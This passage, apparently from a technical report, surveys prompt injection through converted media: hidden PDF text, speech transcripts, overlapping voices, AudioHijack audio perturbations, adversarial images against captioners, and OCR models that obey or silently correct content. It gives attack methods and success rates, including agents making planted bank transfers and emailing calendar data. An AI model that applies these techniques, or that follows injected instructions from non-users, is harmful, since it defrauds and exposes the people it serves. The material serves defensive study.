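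False alarms matter because most documents are harmless. Suppose one in 1,000 incoming files contains a hidden instruction. At the false alarm rate in *CrackedPDFs*, about 4 per cent, staff would check around 40 harmless files for each real case. At PhantomLint's rate, they would check about one. The two rates come from very different documents, so they don't show which tool would do better on a company's own files.

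### Harmless hidden text and harmful visible text

Much invisible text serves a useful purpose. When someone makes a scan searchable, software usually places a layer of recognised text over the image without drawing it. A rule against undrawn text would flag every such file. Comparing the stored text with the visible page works better, because the layer should match the words in the image and an added sentence would stand out. Errors in the old OCR layer can still cause mismatches.

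Image descriptions for blind readers are harder to check because they are supposed to contain words that don't appear on the page. A check that covers them will flag them all, but skipping them lets an attacker use them. Deleting them would make the document less useful to blind readers. An application can instead keep each description and record that it was not visible.

Some hidden text is left in a document by mistake. *Story Beyond the Eye* (Bland, Iyer and Levchenko, 2022) found that some redaction methods cover text with a black box but leave it available to copy. An agent that reads the text layer could repeat a name that the sender thought they had removed. Comparing the text layer with the visible page can also catch this, but the remedy is to withhold the text from the agent, not just to stop the agent from following instructions in it.

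OCR also doesn't match human sight exactly. Murray found that his OCR program could read almost-white letters on a white page, which would make them count as visible, so he added a step that blurs low-contrast areas before OCR. Very small print can cause the opposite error. In one of the three false alarms, a legitimate passage was too small for the program to read properly.

The comparison does not catch text that is visible but has no authority. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reports that rewording a paper's abstract, without changing its scientific content, improved AI reviews in about 38 per cent of cases. The reworded text was all visible, so the comparison would find no mismatch. The scanned invoice with new bank details in 4-point type would also pass. If the scan has no text layer, there is nothing to compare, and if it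 has one, the same sentence appears in both the text layer and the OCR output. A match is evidence that the sentence was on the page, but not that its writer was entitled to change the payment details.

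## Speech: transcripts without speakers

Software can go back to a scanned page to check where a sentence appeared, but a recording has no layout. Several people may speak into one microphone, in turn or at once. The main evidence of who said what is the sound of their voices, which a plain transcript leaves out.

### From the microphone to the prompt

Suppose a manager in a meeting room records a voice message for the accounts agent while a supplier's representative talks nearby and a video plays on a laptop. In a cascaded pipeline, voice activity detection software first marks the stretches that contain speech, whether from the manager, the representative or the laptop, so that later steps can skip the silence. Speech recognition software turns those stretches into words. A diarisation program may then divide the recording by voice, and software uses timestamps to match each word to a speaker.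 The application then puts the transcript into the prompt.

In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) describe systems that diarise (work out who spoke when) before transcribing, which can cut off words where the speaker changes, and others that do both in one model. Four of the five commercial services they tested give each word or segment a single speaker, so the output doesn't show when two people were talking at once.

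Without diarisation, which labels each speaker, the manager's request, the visitor's remark and a line from the video become consecutive sentences in the transcript. An application that pastes them into the user's message gives all three the user's authority under OpenAI's October 2025 rules. Diarisation helps only if the application keeps the labels and matches the right one to the user, because "Speaker B" could be the manager, the visitor or an actor in the video.

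### How often speaker labels are wrong

Researchers usually measure these labels by the diarisation error rate:

*E* = (*M* + *F* + *C*) / *T*

Here *M* is speaking time that the software missed, *F* is time when it labelled a speaker but nobody spoke, *C* is speaking time it credited to the wrong person, and *T* is the total speaking time. Because the error rate also includes *M* and *F*, a rate of 10 per cent doesn't mean that one word in ten is credited to the wrong person.

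In *Benchmarking Diarization Models*, Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 196.6 hours of recordings in several languages. The best had an error rate of 11.2 per cent. Missed speech caused the most errors, followed by confusion between speakers, especially when many people were present.

The rate depends heavily on the recording. Across seven local government meetings in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), it ranged from 0.4 to about 22 per cent, with the highest rates in noisy committee sessions where people talked over each other. The annotators worked by correcting the software's draft, which may have lowered the measured rates.

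Speaker labels from a meeting platform can be much more accurate than labels based on sound alone. *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026) reports that Zoom's participant labels had an error rate of 2.64 per cent in online Spanish lessons, while five programs that used only the sound had rates between 12.04 and 18.91 per cent. The scoring methods differed, so the gap is only approximate. Zoom's advantage presumably comes from its record of which account sent the sound. As with the email address that the scanned invoice came from, the best evidence of origin exists before conversion. But the label identifies the account, so speech from a visitor or television near a participant's microphone may appear under that participant's name.

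An agent that receives many recordings has a harder time tracking speakers, because the same person may be "Speaker A" in one meeting and "Speaker B" in the next. Vispute and colleagues tested this by playing recordings in sequence and adding the same voice-matching system to each commercial service. Their error rate counts missing, wrong and extra words, as well as correct words attributed to the wrong speaker. The table compares error rates when speaker labels could change between recordings with error rates when each person had to keep one label throughout. The researchers cut the long dinner-party recordings into pieces of about five minutes.

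| System | Office meetings, fresh labels (%) | Office meetings, lasting labels (%) | Dinner parties, fresh labels (%) | Dinner parties, lasting labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThyVoice | 35.53 | 34.89 | 53.76 | 55.24 |
| ElevenLabs | 33.57 | 36.13 | 44.25 | 74.22 |
| PyannoteAI | 39.51 | 44.80 | 56.43 | 65.30 |
| AssemblyAI | 37.24 | 48.26 | 63.77 | 77.41 |
| OpenAI | 47.22 | 61.09 | 71.45 | 80.47 |
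| Deepgram | 55.14 | 58.71 | 88.87 | 90.03 |

Much of this error comes from misrecognised words. On the dinner-party recordings, ElevenLabs had an error rate of 35.03 per cent for the words alone. Scoring speaker labels as well raised it to 44.25 per cent, and requiring those labels to be lasting raised it to 74.22 per cent. The researchers did the work at Foyer, which makes ThyVoice, so the ranking deserves some caution. All the recordings came from a single distant microphone and contained a lot of overlapping speech, so a message spoken straight into a phone should be much easier to transcribe.

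The system built on OpenAI's diarising model split the 12 people in the office meetings into 71 identities. If the accounts agent took payment orders only from the manager's identity, splitting the manager's speech across several identities would block genuine orders. Merging the manager with a visitor would be worse, because the visitor could then give orders too.

### Words that nobody said

Some words in a transcript were never spoken by anyone. Whisper's text decoder works like a language model, predicting each token from the audio and the text so far. When the audio contains little or no speech, the decoder relies mostly on patterns learned in training and can still produce a fluent sentence.

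In the best-known study, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for studying the language disorder aphasia. According to Zolkepli's summary in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38 per cent of those inventions were harmful, such as by describing violence or implying false authority. Speakers who paused for longer had more invented text in their transcripts.

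Invented text is much more common when the audio contains no speech. Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on 1,810 such clips. It wrote words for 61.9 per cent of the near-silent clips, 97.0 per cent of the music and 89.9 per cent of other sounds. If a lone full stop counts as output, the rate was 100 per cent for all three. In an earlier study of non-speech sounds, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Whisper produced text for 40.3 per cent of inputs, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Differences in the sounds and software settings probably explain much of the gap. Zolkepli switched off Whisper's feature for retrying doubtful passages, but he points out that vLLM, a popular program for running models, doesn't offer Whisper's usual checks.

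Training can make a model invent less text, but it may also make the model miss real speech. One Malay version of Whisper, trained partly on noise, wrote words for only 16.7 per cent of the near-silent clips, but it recovered only 41.1 per cent of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8 per cent for the model it came from. Zolkepli then trained models on clips without speech and on spoken versions of the phrases that Whisper often invents. The best model wrote words for 2.4 per cent of the near-silent clips and recovered 82.7 per cent of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8 per cent of real recordings without voices. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports reducing invented text on non-speech audio by more than 80 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on speech.

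Most invented text consists of stock phrases, such as thanking viewers for watching, so an agent will seldom find anything in it to act on. Zolkepli didn't test whether agents act on it. The larger problem is that a provenance record would trace the invented words to the manager's voice message, because the transcript did come from that file, even though the manager never said them.

An application can look for invented text by flagging words whose timestamps fall where a separate voice detector finds no speech, much as PhantomLint compares a PDF's stored text with the visible page. The model that OpenAI recommends in place of Whisper doesn't return the timestamps this check needs.

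### Instructions that survive accurate transcription

Planted instructions can reach an agent even when the transcript is accurate. Good speech recognition software will transcribe a clear request from a visitor, a video or a voicemail word for word. Transcription may even make the agent more likely to follow the request, since the models tested in *Render Before Reading* followed planted instructions far more often as text than as speech.

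*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to an instruction that appears in a transcript but was never spoken. The researchers tampered with speech recognition models during training so that one chosen person's voice would make them add a request for a bank transfer to the transcript. The altered models added the request to 96.9 per cent of that person's transcripts. The researchers then gave such transcripts to agents built on GPT-4o and several Claude models in a simulated bank, and the agents made the transfer in up to 87.5 per cent of cases.

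This attack requires access to the model's training. But the agents' part of the test applies more widely, because a visitor's sentence in the transcript would reach the agent as the same kind of input. The agent received the transcript as its main instruction from the user, with no competing task, so these rates show what can happen when an application treats a transcript as the user's own words. They would probably be lower if the application presented the transcript as a document to summarise.

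Attackers can also imitate a transcript without recording anything. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which one entry planted an instruction in an email and presented it as the automatic transcript of a voice memo. The entry used a wider strategy of hiding instructions in ordinary-looking material, which succeeded in 3.4 per cent of about 103,000 attempts. This is evidence about email agents, not about attacks through real voicemail, but it shows why the word "transcript" in a message does not prove where the text came from.

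### A second voice in the same recording

Benchmarks for voice agents have begun to include security. *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 6,000 synthetic spoken queries, in English and six Indic languages, to test whether agents choose and call the right tools, and also includes safety tests. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks by a third party whose spoken instruction overlaps with the user's request. The attacker can't access the system prompt or control what the user says.

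The benchmark has 2,160 attack recordings covering ten methods. Across 11 native audio models, the average attack success rate was 49.37 per cent. Instructions in a foreign language succeeded in 72.36 per cent of trials and those in a dialect in 56.18 per cent, although a listener could hear both. Whispered instructions succeeded in only 5.77 per cent. The most effective method, at 81.55 per cent, hid speech in ultrasound, which people can't hear but some microphones pick up.

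Gemini 3 Pro followed the wrong speaker most often, at an average rate of 69.10 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite least often, at 26.95 per cent. But Flash-Lite completed only 42 per cent of users' requests even without an attack, so its low rate may reflect weak ability more than good security. The planted instructions often imitated system notices, and another model judged the results from simulated tool calls, so the rates don't measure how often a finished product would have caused harm.

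### AudioHijack

An audio clip can carry an instruction that isn't audible as speech. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called AudioHijack, which makes small changes to a clip of speech, music or other sound. The user gives the clip to an assistant along with a separate request, for example to transcribe a meeting or identify a song. The attacker can alter the clip but can't see or change the request. The clip could come from an online video, another participant in a meeting or a message that an agent downloads by itself.

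AudioHijack alters an audio clip until the model begins its reply with words the attacker chose, such as a tool call, and then continues as if the user had asked for it. The researchers optimised each clip against many sample requests so that it would also work with requests they hadn't used. They shaped the changes to resemble room echo. Computed measures of sound quality suggest that the changes are hard to notice, but the study had no human listeners.

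The attacker needs the model's architecture and parameters, which limits the attack mainly to open models and their close relatives. Chen and colleagues tested 13 models with two to nine billion parameters. They tried to induce six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming not to hear the audio, refusing the request, giving false information, delivering a phishing link, adopting a different persona and misusing a tool. Average success rates on new requests ranged from 79 to 96 per cent, except for SpeechGPT, at 15 to 42 per cent. The attack was probably less successful on SpeechGPT because that model represents sound with only 1,000 different tokens, which leaves the attacker less room for fine changes.

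Only three of the models could use tools. One attack aimed to make a model list the user's calendar entries and then email them to the attacker. This worked in 95 per cent of trials on Ultravox but only 59 per cent on Voxtral Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

The attack's success also depends on the length of the recording and how much of it is altered. When the researchers altered 15 seconds of a one-minute recording, the attack on Google's small Gemma-3n model succeeded in 97 per cent of trials. For a ten-minute recording, the rate was 58 per cent with 15 seconds altered and 89 per cent with 30 seconds altered.

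The researchers then sent clips to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. The table gives the success rates.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal (%) | Mistral Voxtral Mini (%) | Mistral Voxtral Small (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims not to hear the audio | 88 | 97 | 57 |
| Refuses the request | 98 | 93 | 65 |
| Gives false information | 83 | 55 | 37 |
| Delivers a phishing link | 67 | 52 | 14 |
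| Adopts a different persona | 53 | 71 | 55 |
| Misuses a tool | 58 | 65 | 41 |

For each misbehaviour, the researchers used 50 trials that had already succeeded on a local model, so the success rates are higher than they would be for untested clips. The local models were open versions of the Microsoft agent and Voxtral Mini. Voxtral Small has the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini but a different language model, and the attack was weaker when the researchers reused Voxtral Mini's clips on it. It is therefore unclear how well AudioHijack would work on an unrelated closed model.

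Most of the defences had little effect. A prompt with examples of attacks lowered the success rate by less than 7 percentage points for four of the six misbehaviours. Asking the model to check whether its reply matched the user's request caught 28 per cent of attacks, with false alarms on 4 per cent of harmless clips. Another detector hid some of the audio tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. At the setting where its miss rate equalled its false-alarm rate, both were between 21 and 36 per cent. Detecting attacks by filtering or otherwise distorting the sound, a method that others developed for speech recognition, worked even less well.

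The best detector examined the model's attention, because altered clips draw attention away from the user's request. It caught 93 per cent of attacks, and 98 per cent of its alarms were correct. When the researchers adapted the attack to disturb attention less, those figures fell to 69 and 90 per cent, while the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 points. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial services don't have.

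AudioHijack targets native audio models, so there is no transcript label to lose. Even if an application correctly recorded that the clip came from a stranger, the model would still produce the attacker's tool call. Stopping the call would require a control outside the model. Chen and colleagues didn't test a cascaded pipeline, which might not react to the same clip at all because the attacker altered it for a different model.

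### When native models behave like transcribers

A native model receives the sound of each voice, so it could in principle tell the user from a visitor, but current models often fail to. In an example from *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), one person asks whether to order the new pasta and another says to get the usual. An assistant may treat this as one person who changed their mind.

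Lee and colleagues tested five models on 2,000 clips in which a second voice interrupts the user. The models handled the interruption as the researchers wanted in only 19 to 24 per cent of cases. The models weren't told how they were expected to respond, so part of the low score may reflect style. But when the researchers told Qwen2.5-Omni that there was a second speaker and whether to heed or ignore them, its score rose only from 24 to 37 per cent.

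Other clips had the same words spoken in a single voice. ChatGPT-4o-audio gave almost the same replies whether one person or two had spoken, with an overlap score of 0.93 out of 1. After Qwen2.5-Omni was trained on examples that included single-voice clips, it scored 83 per cent on the synthetic interruptions and 60 per cent on 100 real recordings, up from 17 per cent. When trained without the single-voice clips, the model often reacted to an interruption that hadn't happened, so it was relying on the words instead of the voices.

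Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, offers an explanation. He measures the extra information in the sound as

Δ*I* = *I*(*A*; *Y*) − *I*(*T*; *Y*)

where *I*(*A*; *Y*) is how much the audio reveals about the correct answer *Y*, and *I*(*T*; *Y*) is how much the transcript reveals. When the difference is close to zero, as when sorting news stories by topic, the hypothesis predicts that a native model and a cascaded pipeline with the same language model will give the same answers and make the same mistakes.

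Billa paired each of three open native models with a pipeline that used Whisper and the same underlying language model. He measured each pair's agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for full agreement. Ultravox and its pipeline scored 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on common-sense questions and 0.75 on sentiment. When both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 96 per cent of the time. On emotion and sarcasm, where tone of voice matters, agreement fell to about 0.5.

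The equivalence is a matter of degree. Qwen2-Audio's agreement with its pipeline was lower, between 0.54 and 0.85 on the tasks where a transcript should be enough. On sarcasm, agreement was close to zero, but the model's accuracy was barely better than guessing, so processing the audio directly had helped little.

Billa also examined the internal representations of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. When he removed the parts that predicted the written words, accuracy fell to almost zero on every task. Removing an equally large random part lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics only from 82.9 to 78.9 per cent. Information about pitch and loudness was still present in the last layers, but Ultravox made little use of it, since removing it lowered its accuracy on emotion by only 3.1 points.

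A plain transcript reveals little about who is speaking, so Δ*I* is large for that question. A native model could use the extra information in the audio, but the results from Lee and colleagues suggest that many models don't. Billa didn't test speaker identity, and the models he used are small or old, so newer ones may do better.

The evidence is also mixed on which design copes better with noise. In Billa's tests, the strongest pipeline lost between 0.5 and 4.2 per cent accuracy when background voices were as loud as the speaker, while the native models lost up to 12.7 per cent on two of the tasks. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained both designs on the same written commands and mostly found the reverse in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*. At that noise level, their larger native model produced the correct smart-home command in 55.33 per cent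 of cases and the matching pipeline in 44.84 per cent. The native model was less reliable on details, and in one example it changed a request for rap music to rock. Both studies measured whether a system understood the words, but neither measured whether it followed the right person.

### What speaker verification can establish

Speaker verification compares a new voice with a stored sample from a known person. An embedding model turns each voice into a list of numbers, and software calculates how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

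similarity = (**e**<sub>1</sub> · **e**<sub>2</sub>) / (‖**e**<sub>1</sub>‖ ‖**e**<sub>2</sub>‖)

The software accepts the speaker if the similarity score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects the real user more often. ThyVoice treats a similarity of 0.5 as a match but requires 0.7 to add the new recording to a stored voice profile.

The profile also has to contain only one person's speech. In a test by Vispute and colleagues on 20 meetings, letting overlapping speech into the profiles raised the error rate with lasting labels from 41.42 to 67.76 per cent.

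Stored samples are impractical on a device that many people share, so Liu and colleagues built a defence that doesn't need them. It splits a recording into a main voice and a quieter one, compares the two, and transcribes the quieter one. If the voices differ and the quieter one contains meaningful words, it blocks the request. The defence cut the success rate of foreign-language instructions from 72.36 to 29.00 per cent.

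The defence wrongly blocked at most 1.5 per cent of harmless requests in a station, in traffic, on a bus or in a park, but 14 per cent in a cafeteria and 35 per cent in an office meeting, the setting in which the manager recorded the message. The researchers also warn that the defence is less reliable against a replay of the user's own voice or a good clone of it.

Even perfect verification would establish only who spoke. The manager might read a supplier's email aloud to a colleague, including its request to change the bank details. The software would correctly recognise the manager's voice, although the supplier wrote the words and the manager was addressing the colleague. Quotation marks could show that the manager was quoting, but a transcript may not include them.

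Verification also checks the sound, not the text that reaches the agent. In the attack by Krčo and colleagues, the voice did belong to the apparent speaker, but that person had not asked for the bank transfer. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful requests. A confirmation that states the amount and the recipient could catch both the supplier's email and the added transfer, though it would interrupt the user.

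## Captions and transcripts written by a language model

Captioning models write their own sentences, and developers now also use general language models to transcribe speech and read documents. The source can influence what these models write, so an outsider may be able to use a picture or recording to choose the words of its caption or transcript.

A record of which program wrote a caption gives little warning that a stranger may in effect have dictated it. The record would correctly name the application's own captioning model, so a developer might trust the caption more than text from a stranger's web page.

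### A web agent with an attacked captioner

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, measured how much such a caption can mislead an agent. They wrote 200 attack tasks for VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classified-ads site, a shopping site and a forum. In each task, a user gives the agent an ordinary job, such as finding a motorcycle, while another user of the site, the attacker, controls only one listing or post. In the image attacks, the attacker may change each colour value in one picture by at most 16 steps out of 256, which people are unlikely to notice.

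The researchers chose tasks that an existing agent could do, and started each run on the page that contained the attacker's content. The results therefore show what happens once an agent sees the picture, not how often it would come across one. A script checked whether the agent had reached the attacker's goal.

All the agents in the table used GPT-4o to choose actions, based on a screenshot and text from the page. Two of them also received captions of the page's images.

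| Source of the captions | Model used to design the attack | Captions that served the attacker (%) | Runs that reached the attacker's goal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight captioner | The captioner itself | 92 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | CLIP | 38 | 19 |
| No captions | CLIP | – | 10 |

For the open-weight captioner, Wu and colleagues used the model's own parameters to find pixel changes that made the attacker's text a likely caption. GPT-4o's parameters are secret, so they used four versions of CLIP, an open model that matches pictures with text, to design the other attacks and relied on GPT-4o reacting similarly.

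The figures don't isolate the effect of captions, because the agent with the open-weight captioner faced a stronger attack. The other two agents faced the same kind of attack, but the self-captioning agent also received each picture by itself, while the agent without captions received the altered picture only as part of a screenshot, where it filled less than 5 per cent of the pixels. In a separate test with other text present, the CLIP attack succeeded 13 per cent of the time when the picture was small compared with the page and 38 per cent when it was large.

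When the attacker could write text in the listing instead of altering its picture, attacks succeeded 40 per cent of the time. If the captioner could be attacked, someone who could change only a photograph therefore had almost as much power over the agent as someone who could write to it directly.

### Influence on each edge of the graph

To find out where an attack gains or loses force, Wu and colleagues drew each agent as a graph. Each node is a component, such as the captioner or the model that chooses actions, and each edge carries one component's output to the next. They gave every edge *e* a weight

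λ(*e*) = E[AdvIn(*c*)]

where *c* is the output that passes along the edge and E is the average over runs. AdvIn(*c*) is 1 if a later component that followed *c* perfectly would reach the attacker's goal, and 0 if it would not. The weight is therefore the highest attack success rate that this output alone could cause.

Suppose 80 per cent of captions contain instructions for the next model to pursue the attacker's goal, and the model follows half of those instructions. The edge from the captioner has a weight of 0.8, because a fully obedient model would have followed all of them. The edge that carries the model's actions has a weight of 0.4. The drop from 0.8 to 0.4 measures how much the model resisted. A developer can measure the captioner's edge once and reuse the figure when considering another model to read the captions.

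With the open-weight captioner, the weight fell from 0.92 to 0.31 as the attack passed through GPT-4o. The captioner therefore stopped almost none of the attacks, and GPT-4o stopped about two thirds of those that had taken over the caption.

Wu and colleagues tested an evaluator, which reviews an agent's finished run and can tell the agent to try again. It helped only when it had accurate information. When the evaluator received a clean caption, the attack success rate fell from 31 to 25 per cent. When it received the attacker's caption, the rate rose to 36 per cent, because the evaluator accepted more harmful runs and sent some good ones back with bad advice.

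### Warnings, paraphrases and second captions

Wu and colleagues tried several defences against the attack on the open-weight captioner. They marked off the page content from the instructions, and told GPT-4o to ignore commands in the content and to trust the image over the caption when the two disagreed. This did not lower the attack success rate, and neither did telling the agent to stop as soon as it detected a command or a mismatch. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text lowered the rate only from 31 to 27.5 per cent.

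A consistency check worked much better. The application sent each picture to GPT-4o separately, asked for a new caption and replaced the old one if the two disagreed. This reduced the attack success rate to almost zero, but it requires an extra model call for every picture, and 70 per cent of the pages in the test had more than ten pictures. An attacker who knows about the check can also target GPT-4o's caption. The CLIP attack had controlled 38 per cent of those captions, so Wu and colleagues put the upper limit on such an attack's success rate at 38 per cent.

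Companies have since replaced the models tested here. GPT-4V, the oldest, did what the attacker wanted in 67 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues guessed that training in the instruction hierarchy explained the improvement. If so, newer models may resist commands in captions even better, but that training helps much less against captions that contain no command.

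### False descriptions and planted commands

Some attacks in the study tried to change the agent's goal, for example by making it choose the attacker's listing whatever the user had asked for. The others gave the agent a false belief about an item's colour, price, mileage or seller. If a user asks for the cheapest motorcycle and a caption gives a false price, the agent can follow the request and still pick the attacker's listing.

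A rule against following commands in images offers no protection here, as with the misleading text in the surgical videos. A trust label that lets an agent use a document's facts but not its requests would still let it use the false price. The agent would need some reason to doubt the caption, such as a different price in the listing's price field.

A caption can also mislead without stating anything false. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, altered pictures so that open models answered questions about them with a chosen slant. In one example, a user asked how a sharp fall in a share price might affect investors' confidence. The answer presented the fall as a chance to buy when the model was given one version of the chart, and emphasized the danger when it was given another. Both answers were consistent with the chart, so a check that compares two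 captions for contradictions could miss the manipulation.

Some of these pictures changed a model's behaviour more than written instructions did. For example, LLaVA answered in French or Spanish when given a picture altered to make it do so, although it had not followed the same instruction as text. Testing a defence only with written commands may therefore understate the effect an image can have.

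### Later attacks on captions

*CaptionFool* (Parekh, March 2026) showed that an attacker can reuse one set of changes on many pictures instead of calculating new ones for each. The attack targets BLIP, an open captioning model that divides a picture into 577 patches. Parekh used a small set of photographs to find changes to a few patches that would produce a chosen caption, then added the same altered patches to 50 other pictures. Altering seven patches, about 1.2 per cent of the picture, gave average success rates of 94 to 96 per cent for three groups of target words, compared with 46 to 61 per cent when only three patches were altered.

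The target captions were all short, just "a picture of a" followed by a word or name, so the study doesn't show that seven patches could produce a long command. One example caption has the target word "bottle" in a sentence about a person on a motorcycle, which suggests that the word only had to appear in the caption. Parekh also didn't limit how much each patch could change, so a person might notice the altered squares. The attack requires full access to the captioner, and Parekh did not test it on other captioners or on an agent. The study is good evidence that an open captioner can be easy to control, but it provides little evidence about what an agent would do next.

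*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that altered pictures can also make closed models describe a different scene. The researchers designed the changes using only three open CLIP models, then tested them on ten commercial models. Another language model compared the caption of each altered picture with a caption of the intended scene, and an attack counted as successful if the similarity score was above 0.5. The average success rate was 77.1 per cent, with rates of 77.2 per cent for GPT-5.4, 81.6 per cent for Claude 4.6 and 80.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1.

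The altered pictures also reduced average accuracy on specific questions from 60.7 to 16.1 per cent across six of the models. More reasoning did not reliably protect against them, and the pictures fooled GPT-5.5 slightly more often at high reasoning effort (70 per cent) than with none (64 per cent). When Nie and colleagues halved the maximum change to the pixels, the average success rate on six models fell from 81.4 to 47.7 per cent.

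Older attacks work less well on newer models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reported success rates above 90 per cent on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Nie and colleagues found that the same method succeeded only 29.1 per cent of the time on GPT-5.4, though the two studies may have measured success differently. The new attack succeeded 77.2 per cent of the time on GPT-5.4, which suggests that the drop does not reflect lasting protection.

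Training the image encoder on attacks may help more. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), attackers with full access to a standard LLaVA model could fully control its captions, while versions whose encoders were trained on attacks mostly resisted and still captioned images well. The largest pixel changes in that test were half the size of those in Nie and colleagues' main experiment.

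Nie and colleagues did not test agents or planted commands. Their results make it likely that an outsider can still falsify a current model's caption, but not that an agent would act on the false caption as often as GPT-4o did.

### Converters that answer instead of converting

An attacker may not need to alter pixels if the converter is a general language model. The model receives the developer's request to transcribe or translate in the same sequence as the material. If the material contains a question or a command, the model may respond to it instead of converting it.

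When OpenAI released transcription models built on GPT-4o, Willison (2025) worried in *New audio models from OpenAI* that speech resembling an instruction might be missing from the transcript, and that OCR by language models carried the same risk. His evidence came from a text-to-speech model that accepts stage directions inside the script. In his tests, it sometimes followed a direction to whisper and sometimes read part of it aloud. An OpenAI employee said that an earlier audio model would often say "Rome" when asked to read aloud a question about the capital of Italy, but he expected such errors to be "quite rare" in the new model.

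Reports about other converters describe the same failure. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash Transcriptions*, a post on a Google developer forum, the user Quinn_Damerell wrote that the model answered the speaker about 5 per cent of the time. When someone asked which model it was, it usually gave its name instead of transcribing the question, although the system prompt instructed it never to answer and included that question as an example. The 5 per cent is one developer's estimate, and another user replied that transcription worked correctly when they tried it.

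Google Translate had a similar problem after Google moved it to Gemini models in late 2025. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* describes how users entered a question in Chinese with an English instruction below it, and got an answer instead of a translation of the instruction. Some readers of the forum post *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model* could not reproduce this, and one could only with automatic language detection on. The case is still useful evidence because the product had one narrow purpose and millions of ordinary users.

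Controlled tests support these accounts. Hwang, Kim and colleagues found in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* that models confuse the material with the task when the material looks like an instruction, even if the prompt tells them to keep the two apart. In an extreme example from *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, the small Qwen model obeyed 89 of 90 commands it was supposed to transcribe. Audio models can also add words. *LLaSO* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni routinely ended its output with an offer of more help, which an agent could mistake for something the speaker said.

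The risk depends on how a developer trains the converter. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) reports that speech recognition is shifting towards systems built on large language models, but that developers still train these systems only on transcripts. A model trained only to transcribe speech should be less likely to answer it than a general assistant prompted for a transcript. Willison suggested using Whisper or another older system for sensitive work. This avoids most of the problem, but Whisper tends to invent text during silence.

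When a converter follows a planted command, the agent may never see the command. Suppose the supplier's invoice contains a line instructing an OCR model to report a different total, and the model does so. The accounts agent then receives an ordinary invoice with the wrong amount. A filter on the extracted text would find nothing suspicious, and an agent that follows the instruction hierarchy perfectly would have no instruction to reject.

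### OCR that corrects what it reads

Language models can also change a document that contains no attack. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested 15 OCR systems on 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. They altered about 5 per cent of the characters by scrambling words, inserting random letters or swapping in letters that look similar, and printed the altered text clearly. A faithful system should copy the altered text exactly.

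On the English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate of two traditional OCR programs by at most 0.72 percentage points. The rise was as much as 6.9 points for general-purpose models that read images, but no more than 0.23 points for one of them, Gemini 3 Flash, so a language model can be as faithful as traditional OCR.

Many of the errors came from the models writing the likely word instead of the scrambled one shown. In 24 per cent of its errors on scrambled English words, GPT-5.4-mini wrote the original word. The figure was 59 per cent for olmOCR, a model built for reading documents, and zero for the two traditional programs. Errors were uncommon, however. GPT-5.4-mini got 3.37 per cent of the scrambled words wrong, so it restored fewer than one in 100 of them.

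Such corrections can still matter when a small oddity is the warning sign. A fraudulent invoice might use a real supplier's name with one letter changed. If the OCR model restores the usual spelling, neither the agent nor a clerk reading the transcript will see the difference. In a closer test of Qwen3-VL-4B, the model restored 6 per cent of the words with lookalike letters but none of the random strings. An account number contains no familiar word for a model to restore, although the model can still misread it. DAISY's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* calls silent correction a defect for accessible documents, even when the model's version is better.

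The alterations also caused errors elsewhere on the page. Scrambling some words raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the untouched words from 0.40 to 2.93 per cent. Garbled text in one part of an invoice might therefore make a model misread another part, and a confidence score for the garbled part alone would not reveal the misreading.

Lee, Ak and colleagues told two models not to correct anything, which reduced the damage by roughly 30 to 50 per cent but made the models slightly less accurate on clean pages. For legal documents and other work that needs exact wording, the researchers recommend traditional OCR or a carefully chosen specialist model.

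### When a model's output becomes its history

A planted instruction can gain authority when a model repeats it. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, demonstrated this with LLaVA and PandaGPT, two early open models. They altered a picture or sound clip so that the model's first reply contained the attacker's instruction. Since the model receives its earlier replies again with each new message, the second reply is

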